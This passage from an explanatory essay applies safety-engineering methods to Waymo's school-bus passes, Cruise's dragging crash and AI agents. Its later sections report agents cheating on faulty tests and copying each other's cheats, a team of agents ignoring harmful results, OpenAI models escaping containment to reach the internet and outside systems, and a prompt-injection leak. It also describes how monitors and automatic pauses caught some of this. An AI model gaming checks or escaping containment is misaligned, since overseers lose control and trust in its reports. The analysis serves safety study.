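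Waymo's own monitoring had also recorded a car passing a bus on September 22. In October its engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

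The hazard came from combining the unchanged old feature with the new prediction method, which may have been better on average. STPA is meant to find this kind of cause. Because such combinations can create hazards, a clean record with old software is weak evidence about a new release.

Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. The fix made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way. On December 10, the company filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, but they needed no further work because they already had the fix.

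### Passes that the explanation didn't cover

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour, all from between September 25 and November 14. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 passes, according to an email from an NHTSA official (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven of those passes were missing from Waymo's count. In one case, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

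Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless car safety for about 30 years, noticed a similar gap. Waymo's explanation concerns cars that were already stopping for the bus, but Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the cars in the videos never visibly stopped or even slowed down. If he is right, the cars had at least one other problem, possibly in recognising the bus or its signals. The fix included some other improvements around school buses, which Waymo didn't describe.

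The district's transport director offered Waymo buses and a parking lot for a test in early December. The test lasted four hours and used two Waymo cars and seven district buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the director as saying that "another two or three violations" followed. This isn't surprising, because even 100 correct stops in those four hours would have been compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 100, and a parking lot has no oncoming traffic or children running late.

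### The wrong answer from Michigan

One later pass had a cause that changing the car's priorities could not have removed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate anyone, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

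The car was already in a safe state, and the human agent took it out of it. The agent was nominally a human decision point, with the authority and practical ability to keep the car where it was. The preliminary report doesn't show whether the agent met the other two conditions, a clear view of the lights and enough time to look.

Waymo calls this arrangement "advice, not control", but the distinction does little to protect a child in the road if the car acts on the advice. In a 2026 industry survey by Senator Markey's office, every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the office cites the NTSB case as a reason to doubt this. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). That ratio could be fine if cars seldom ask for help, but how often the agents are wrong matters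 more. Waymo could measure this by mixing questions with known answers into the agents' work.

Forty days before the incident, NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the role of remote staff around stopped school buses and the criteria those staff used to let a car proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

### CAST: why did it make sense at the time?

An incident analysis is weak if it stops at "the agent made a mistake," even when that is true. CAST (causal analysis based on system theory) is a method for going further. Leveson developed it as the counterpart of STPA and describes it in her 2019 handbook. Analysts use STPA to work forward from a control structure to possible accidents, and CAST to find out why the control structure didn't prevent an accident that has happened.

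The investigators begin by collecting the facts, naming the loss and hazard, and listing questions about the events. They draw the control structure as it was at the time of the incident. For each controller, human or automatic, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and what information or assumptions made that action seem right. Next they look for problems that affect many controllers, such as poor communication, pressure to expand, or gradual changes that nobody reviewed. They end with recommendations and a plan for checking whether they worked.

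The emphasis on what people knew at the time partly guards against hindsight. Anyone who has watched the bus-camera video knows that the answer was "Yes", but the agent saw something else, perhaps a small, delayed image attached to one of many similar questions.

A CAST analysis of the January incident might look like this. The answers are still unknown, so the middle column contains questions.

| Controller | What investigators would ask | A change that could follow |
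| --- | --- | --- |
| The car's software | Why did it ask, when it had correctly stopped? Did it have any evidence of its own against the "No"? | Wait for the bus to move whenever the car has detected a stop arm |
| The remote agent | Could the agent see the lights and the arms? Was "not sure" a possible answer? | A longer video clip and a third answer |
| The staff who design the questions | Had they analysed what happens after a wrong "No"? | A second agent has to confirm any answer that releases a car near a school bus |
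| Waymo's safety board | Did its review of the recall include remote staff? | Add the agents to the hazard analysis |
| NHTSA | Did it get an answer to its December question, and when? | Shorter deadlines when children are at risk |

Retraining the agent, the obvious response to "human error", would change none of this. The first change in the table would probably help most because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention, though it would sometimes make a car wait behind a parked bus for no reason.

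CAST has much the same weaknesses as STPA. Its result depends on who draws the diagram, and little independent evidence shows that it finds more than another careful investigation would. But it does make the remote agent harder to leave out. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from January 2026.

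### Did the fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after November 17, 2025, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. A recall query can lead to another recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

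The claim that most incidents came after the fix is weak evidence by itself that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026. Suppose the cars had passed 10 buses a month for two months before the fix, and the fix removed 80% of passes per mile. With twice the driving, they would pass 4 a month, or 24 over the next six months of school. So 55% of the 44 passes would have come after a fix that mostly worked. NHTSA has the real counts, but Bot Mutiny reports that the agency marked the total as confidential.

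Austin's numbers are more informative because the district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. It recorded 14 passes in roughly 11 weeks between the start of the school year and November 5, or 1.27 a week. It recorded another five between November 20 and the middle of January, a period with about five weeks of school, excluding holidays.

Suppose an engineer at Waymo was 90% confident in November that the fix had removed nine-tenths of the passes, and otherwise thought it had changed nothing. The first possibility predicts an average of 0.64 passes in five weeks and the second predicts 6.4. The Poisson formula, which gives the probability of a count when its average is known, puts the chance of exactly five passes at 0.05% in the first case and 15% in the second. The engineer multiplies each by the initial confidence:

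The fix worked: 0.9 × 0.0005 = 0.00045

The fix changed nothing: 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015

The engineer had been confident that the fix worked, but after five events over some school weeks, the probability that it did is 0.00045 ÷ (0.00045 + 0.015), or about 3%. The engineer's estimate of the rate rises from 0.24 passes a week to 1.24.

These two are not the only possibilities. A fix that halved the rate would predict 3.2 passes, and five or more would be unremarkable. Waymo was also expanding in Austin, which could have hidden some improvement. But the count more or less rules out that the November update had nearly solved the problem, and Waymo had some evidence of this before it filed the recall. The district had reported a twentieth citation by December 1, according to CBS News, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*.

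The same arithmetic supports Waymo's reply. The last reported pass in Austin was on March 25, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The schools were open for about 20 weeks between November 6 and that date. If the cameras and the ticketing worked as before, 20 weeks without a citation give an upper bound of 0.15 passes a week, almost 90% below the original rate. So it is quite possible that the November fix failed and a later one worked. But the claim comes from Waymo, and a lack of citations is much weaker evidence in cities where the buses have no cameras.

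### Safety performance indicators

The safety performance indicators that UL 4600 calls for should show that a claim in a safety case is no longer true before a school district's cameras do. Each indicator is tied to one claim and has a threshold set in advance. If the measurement crosses the threshold, somebody has to revisit the argument.

A general performance measure such as Waymo's low overall crash rate could not have revealed the school-bus problem, because none of the passes caused a collision. A suitable claim would be that a car that meets a school bus with active signals stops and stays stopped until they are off. The indicator would be the share of encounters in which it doesn't. Waymo says its cars have thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*. Suppose the threshold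 is 1 pass in 10,000 encounters and the cars have 1,000 encounters a week. If the cars met that threshold, the chance of two or more passes in the same week would be less than 1 in 200, so a second pass within a week should be enough to trigger a review.

Some indicators give a warning before anyone breaks a rule. Waymo could count how often remote agents contradict what the car has detected. At the water plant, the safety case assumes that few errors affect both outlet sensors. The operators could test a sample by hand every day and count the days on which both sensors read too high or both read too low. If the two drift together, the fault tree is wrong, whereas one sensor failing alone is a maintenance problem.

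The indicator depends on somebody recognising the event. If a car fails to see the stop arm, its log may show an ordinary parked bus, and the count stays at zero. An indicator based on the system's own perception therefore needs an independent check, such as footage from the bus cameras.

It also helps to decide beforehand what happens when an indicator crosses its threshold. In November 2025 the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off Austin's roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined and, when it announced the recall, said it believed its recent updates were sufficient. Koopman argues that the company should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operating domain until it had solved the problem.

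Waymo answered that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. This deserves some weight, since without the cars their riders would still have to travel, and some would drive less safely than a Waymo. But the company had options besides running as normal or stopping. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars at school times, or avoiding bus stops, whose locations and times school districts publish. Waymo would have found it easier to accept a rule written before the first incident, such as "after three passes in a month, cars avoid active bus routes until we know the cause", than a demand from an angry school district.

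### What Cruise left out

Waymo's loop was weakest at causal analysis and testing. At Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, the loop broke at reporting.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath it. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

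Pulling over normally puts a car in a safe state, but here it was an unsafe control action caused by a wrong process model, which lacked the woman's location. An STPA team that asked when pulling over is unsafe would have had a fair chance of identifying the case where someone is under the car.

Cruise staff met several regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging by then. In the meetings, staff relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. In some meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the regulators from seeing the end of the video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that staff had intended to deceive the regulators.

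A regulator who knew only about the first impact would have concluded that a human driver had caused the crash and the robotaxi had braked promptly. The events missing from that account, after the first impact, were the ones that mattered for the hazard analysis. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change what they do after a crash. Cruise estimated that a similar crash could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so test driving might never have revealed the flaw. The company later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over its false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

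### Who has to report what

Cruise owed NHTSA those reports under a standing order from 2021, which requires companies to report crashes of automated cars. The deadline for serious crashes is now five days. When a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28. But the order covers only crashes, so nobody had to report a car that passed a school bus and hit no one. NHTSA learned of the first such case from the media.

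The EU's AI Act sets a wider reporting duty for high-risk systems, which include many used for benefits, hiring and infrastructure. Providers must report incidents that lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. That last category could have covered something like Robodebt. The duty was to start in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

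California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but one part applies even if no one has been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

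Aviation has a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying.

| Scheme | Who reports | Deadline | Events without harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated cars | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for minor ones | No |
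| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Providers | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A few |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Voluntary, but within 10 days for protection from penalties | Yes |

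The false police tip in Philadelphia would probably have triggered none of the three mandatory duties.

### Near misses

The aviation scheme grew out of a crash that sharing a warning from an earlier near miss could have prevented. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

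NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System because pilots would hesitate to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which can take away their licences. NASA staff remove names from the reports and send out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement, and it generally waives the penalty if the pilot reported in time and the violation was accidental. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

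AI has no such scheme with comparable reach, but part of the design would transfer easily. For example, the held sensor at the water plant would be a near miss if nobody fell ill. The technician who pressed "hold" is best placed to report it, and will do so more readily if the plant treats it as a design flaw. Other water companies with the same sensor would also want to know.

Near misses are harder to report for AI systems than for aircraft. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows it, but there may be no witness when a benefits system nearly cuts off the wrong person. Reporting for AI therefore depends more on logs, sampling and equipment like the bus cameras, and on companies being willing to share what they find.

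### What incident databases can show

Several public databases collect reports of AI failures, mostly from news stories. The AI Incident Database has done this since 2020, and its editors group reports of the same event. The OECD's monitor finds incidents in news articles automatically.

One good incident report can be enough for hazard analysis, because it proves that such an event can happen. A team that has read about the Cruise incident might ask whether its own system's safe state could hurt someone. Reading these reports takes little effort and can help a team find some hazards it would not have imagined.

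The databases can't show how often failures happen, or which systems are safer. For example, the number of recorded school-bus incidents was 24 in Austin by mid-January and six in Atlanta. Austin has a camera on every bus, while Koopman says that reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the incident as it happens. Differences in detection could explain the entire gap. Similarly, a total could rise because systems got worse, people used them more or journalists took more interest.

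Even perfect counts would have to be divided by the number of vehicles or the miles driven before they could be compared. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers, compared with Waymo's 24. Koopman divides by the number of vehicles. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so it had 12 passes per 100 cars, about twelve times the human rate of roughly 1 per 100. But based on the company's national figures, each of its cars drives about 1,300 miles a week, perhaps six times as far as a typical American car. Per mile, Waymo's rate is about twice the human rate, and that difference is within the error of such rough numbers.

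Miles driven aren't the right denominator for the rate of passing stopped school buses either, because a car on the road during the school run meets more buses than one parked at an office. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Until Waymo or NHTSA publishes that number and someone estimates the same for human drivers, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's vehicles or human drivers are more likely to pass a stopped bus when they encounter one.

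## Do these methods work for general-purpose AI agents?

A driverless car can do only a few things, such as steer, brake and accelerate, yet Waymo's engineers failed to foresee one way it could drive past a school bus. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, choosing which tool to use at each one. Its tools might include a web browser, an email account and a command line, and its developers often don't know what users will ask it to do.

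Hazard analysts normally start with a defined task, operating domain and type of output. The water plant's AI system has one task, setting a dose, and operates on one river. Its output is a number, so a HAZOP team can go through the ways it can be too high, too low or late. An agent with 20 tools that takes ten steps can choose among about 10 trillion sequences of tools, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

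Nearly all of those sequences are harmless, and the dangerous ones may consist of steps that are each harmless alone. Doshi and colleagues cite a case in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and then publish the contents. Programmers need agents to do both, so banning either step would make the agent much less useful.

### A calendar agent with two rules

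Doshi and colleagues think STPA can still work if the agent has a narrow job. Their example is the calendar agent whose email revealed a user's medical appointment. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email.

The analysis first identifies who has an interest in the agent and what each of those people values, then defines a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at a meeting value timely notice, so finding out late that it has moved is also a loss. The analysis then identifies agent behaviour that could cause these losses and derives two requirements. The agent must leave private information out of emails about a change unless the user has authorised sharing it, and it must promptly tell everyone attending about the change.

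A language model may or may not follow such sentences, and ordinary software can't check them as written. Doshi and colleagues therefore translate them into rules about tool calls:

- **Data flow:** The details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, and so is any information derived from them. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient.
- **Tool order:** The agent must follow each change to an event directly with one email to every attendee.

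If Bob is attending the work meeting but not the medical appointment, an email to him can include the meeting's title and new time. It can't include anything from the appointment, not even a vague phrase such as "a health matter". The agent doesn't have to classify the appointment as sensitive, because the same rule would apply to a haircut.

Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and treat it in one of four ways.

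| Tier | What the software does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private details flow into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | One email to each attendee after a change |
| Allowlist | Lets the action through without asking | The first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Private information might belong in an email |

The tiers can conflict. One cautious policy in the paper blocks every email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and the tool-order rule requires emails once it has moved the meeting. With both rules in force, the agent could never finish the job. A more flexible option is to remove unrelated events from the text the model can see before it writes the email. Developers could also restrict the agent to an approved template with blanks for the meeting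 and its new time, but then it couldn't negotiate a time by email, which was one reason for using an agent.

### What the model check leaves out

To test the rules, Doshi and colleagues described the tools, messages and privacy labels in Alloy, a language based on formal logic. Alloy's analyser tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants, so the rules didn't prevent leaks by blocking everything the agent did.

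Within its limits, this is much stronger evidence than testing. Running 3,000 trials without a failure supports an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, while the analyser tries every sequence up to the chosen length. But it searched a description of an agent, and no language model was running. Software to intercept real tool calls is still planned, as are tests with a wider set of tools and measurements of how often users would have to answer questions.

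The rules also depend on correct labels. Each tool would need labels stating what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has only optional hints like these, and Doshi and colleagues want to make such labels compulsory. Suppose a company's agents handle 1,000 private events a week and the calendar wrongly labels one in 1,000 as public. On average, one event a week then has no protection, even though the software enforces every rule. The guarantee becomes a probability of failure, which the company can estimate fairly easily by checking a sample of labels. For outside tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels.

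The two rules also cover only the two losses they were written to prevent. An agent could move a job interview to midnight and still obey both rules, as long as it promptly emailed everyone. The paper mentions mistakes of this sort, such as rescheduling a high-priority meeting. More rules could cover these, but someone would have to define "high-priority" in terms that software can check.

### Checking one model with another

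When nobody can write such a rule, developers often use a second model to check the first. According to Doshi and colleagues, this makes the system more likely to catch a problem but doesn't guarantee that it will. A safety analyst could accept that, since the water plant's valve isn't guaranteed to work either, but would need to know whether the checker counts as a separate layer.

Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in one task out of 100, and a checker misses one error in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected error in 1,000 tasks, but this estimate holds only if the agent's errors are no harder for the checker to catch than those it was tested on. If both models misread the same kind of document, the real figure could be close to one in 100. This is the same common-cause problem as with the water plant's two sensors, but it has no fix as simple as buying a different bottle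 of calibration solution.

Developers can plant known errors to measure how often two checkers miss the same ones. If they plant 1,000 errors and each checker misses 100, independent checkers would both miss about ten. If both miss the same 60, the pair has a miss rate of 6% instead of 1%. The planted errors should come from real agents' work so that the test is realistic.

Two studies from November 2026 found other ways one agent's failure depends on another's, though they don't measure this overlap. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

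Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams and could see a shared record of each teammate's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. The share of these agents that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted.

Imagine four such agents working one after another. If their cheating were independent, all four would cheat with this probability:

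0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0000026, or about 1 in 390,000

If the check accepts the first agent's cheat and the others see it, the calculation changes:

0.04 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.033, or about 1 in 30

An analyst who tested the agents one at a time and multiplied the results would be wrong by a factor of about 13,000. In this team, 83% of the first agent's cheats would spread to all the other agents, whereas only 1% of failures had a shared cause in NASA's textbook example of backup components.

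These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary work, because the agents had no honest way to pass. They also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated even with an empty record, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Developers usually give every agent in a team much the same instructions, so one careless sentence can affect them all, making it another common cause of failure.

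### A good reviewer isn't enough

Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a better result than most of the human reviewers achieved in the radiology experiments. Yet 59 of the 172 workers cheated after seeing a cheat, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw. It is hard to tell how much the rejected examples contributed, because 33% of agents in an earlier team experiment cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

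In an experiment that gives a cleaner comparison, copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat. Layer-of-protection analysis treats the frequency of the original error as fixed and multiplies it by the reviewer's miss rate. If the share of agents that cheat rises from 4% to 68% because they have seen one cheat, the same reviewer lets through 17 times as many cheats.

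The obvious fix is to keep a rejected cheat out of the shared record. Some of Vaid's results suggest that separating agents in this way would help. On a second problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

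Early warnings also helped. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after a warning from one honest agent, and to 2 after two warnings. A warning helped much less once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

Another possible fix is to use a different model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. By the rule of three, its cheating rate under those conditions is probably below 4%. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an older one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A developer who chooses a checker by its maker's reputation could easily end up with a model that copies cheats.

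### Eight coders and nobody in charge of safety

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of AI agents that could fail without any agent cheating. They asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders, with the same Anthropic model playing all nine roles.

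The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. The other 73 cost $500 each, which brings the average to at least $1,445. Every agent and team therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money, and according to the instructions, a missed case is fatal.

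The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs with all five models. The gap was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, at 59 percentage points, or 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. Each figure is an average over roughly 30 runs. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task, so its results there would not have predicted its sepsis result.

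Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to others. In one sense they were following instructions, since each coder stayed within its own module, and an agent that rewrites others' work without permission can also be dangerous.

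One attempted fix gave every coder its own AI reviewer that had to approve each module. The reviewers did not close the gap, even when instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. An analyst who counted them as a layer of protection would have expected a large improvement. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

In the most reliable fix, the project manager wrote down the safety requirements for the complete program, and one coder became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any module. In STPA terms, the requirements are safety constraints and the coder is a controller with the authority to enforce them. The experiment didn't test STPA, but it supports the idea that safety has to be managed across the whole system.

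The study treats the single agent's behaviour as the target, though a hospital might not agree with every choice that agent makes. The target still seems fair here, where the trade-off is between deaths and a budget. Some of the trouble would probably disappear if the hospital said which goal came first.

### Estimating the risk of an advanced model

Nuclear engineers combine fault trees and event trees into a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a plant will cause harm of each severity. Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version for general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors start from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and trace paths from these to harm in society. They place each path in a band for likelihood and another for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions.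 They then compile the results into a report card with an overall estimate.

Bands show uncertainty that single numbers hide, but they widen quickly as probabilities are multiplied along a path. Suppose a path has four steps and each probability could be ten times too high or too low. If all four errors point the same way, the product is off by a factor of 10,000. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor closer to 100. The experiments with teams give reason to worry that the errors will point the same way, because an assessor who has only tested agents alone may underestimate several steps at once.

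An estimate that loose can't show that a model meets a target such as one disaster in 10,000 years. It could still show that one path to disaster is far more likely than the rest, and critics can challenge specific assumptions because they are written down. Reactor analysts at least had records of how often pumps and valves failed. Assessors of AI agents have far fewer records, and the model may change before they finish the assessment.

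### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that an internal service that supplied software packages let agents reach the internet and leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. An analyst who had treated the agents' separation from each other and from the internet as independent layers would have missed that one service could defeat both.

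On September 28, the company published guidelines for making a safety argument before training goes ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. A Chinese news account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

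- The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
- Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
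- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

This addresses part of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues that frontier safety cases rely too much on tests at release. The dissent report also assigns someone to find defeaters, which is a sensible precaution against confirmation bias, though a colleague is less independent than a regulator. People can also decide well whether to continue a training run, because the decision is slow and they can stop the run. The automatic pause is a good design for faster decisions, and it treats a missing reply as a reason to stop, unlike Robodebt, which treated it as agreement.

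OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This is a real obstacle, since tests of one model may reveal little about its successor, whereas tests of a valve are still evidence about the same design a year later.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers release as well as training. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the company relies on four defences: alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), containment, software that blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it in their work and another before the public can use it.

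OpenAI also concedes that during research it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring, much as the water plant's engineers give the dosing model no credit. When staff start using a model, it gains access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The argument for safety then relies less on barriers that engineers can inspect and more on alignment. The model has passed more tests by then, but engineers can still only sample its behaviour.

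One episode shows how the layers performed. On September 20, an agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

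Monitoring worked when containment failed, as layered safeguards are meant to do, but the response was slow between the alert and the stop. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that alone would have saved little time in September if nobody had given the order. The more valuable change is that a job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Frontier research jobs also stop producing output if the central control breaks down, so its failure leads to a safe state.

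### Narrower tasks or better theory

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a PhD student in safety research at York, doubts that improvements of this kind are enough. Long argues that it isn't clear how to apply safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether it works there, because anyone who tries soon runs into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the study of what an agent is and how it reasons and pursues goals.

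The first step of a safety argument, as Long describes it, is to draw a boundary around the system. The boundary should enclose everything the designer is responsible for, which is usually what the designer controls. Drawing it too small leaves out real risks, while drawing it too large makes the designer answer for things nobody at the company can change.

Drawing the system boundary takes a few minutes for the water plant, but it is harder for an agent asked to run an online shop. The agent might write a pricing program, rent a server to run it on, and hand customer complaints to another company's agent. The pricing program might keep changing prices after the first agent has finished. An analyst could argue for including or excluding each of these, and an STPA diagram drawn at the start would have contained none of them. The operating domain is equally hard to define because the agent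 can sign up for new services, whereas the plant's model can't switch to another river.

Doshi and colleagues avoid these questions by limiting their agent to calendar tasks, so they need no theory of agency. They argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precise requirements for them, and that narrow agents are more manageable and still useful. They accept that a narrow agent has less autonomy, and add that some high-stakes work may call for no agent at all.

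The two positions are compatible in principle, because Long writes about highly capable systems and Doshi and colleagues write about systems that do one job. They conflict in practice if most of the value of agents lies in work that won't fit into narrow jobs. Companies seem to expect this. OpenAI, for instance, put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Advice to build a narrow agent instead, such as one that manages a calendar, is of little use to the people supervising that work.

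Narrow tasks can also add up to a broad one. Each coder in the sepsis experiment wrote a single module, and the harm came from the program they made together. Narrowing the tasks therefore makes the method work again only if the analysis covers the whole team and somebody is responsible for the hazard.

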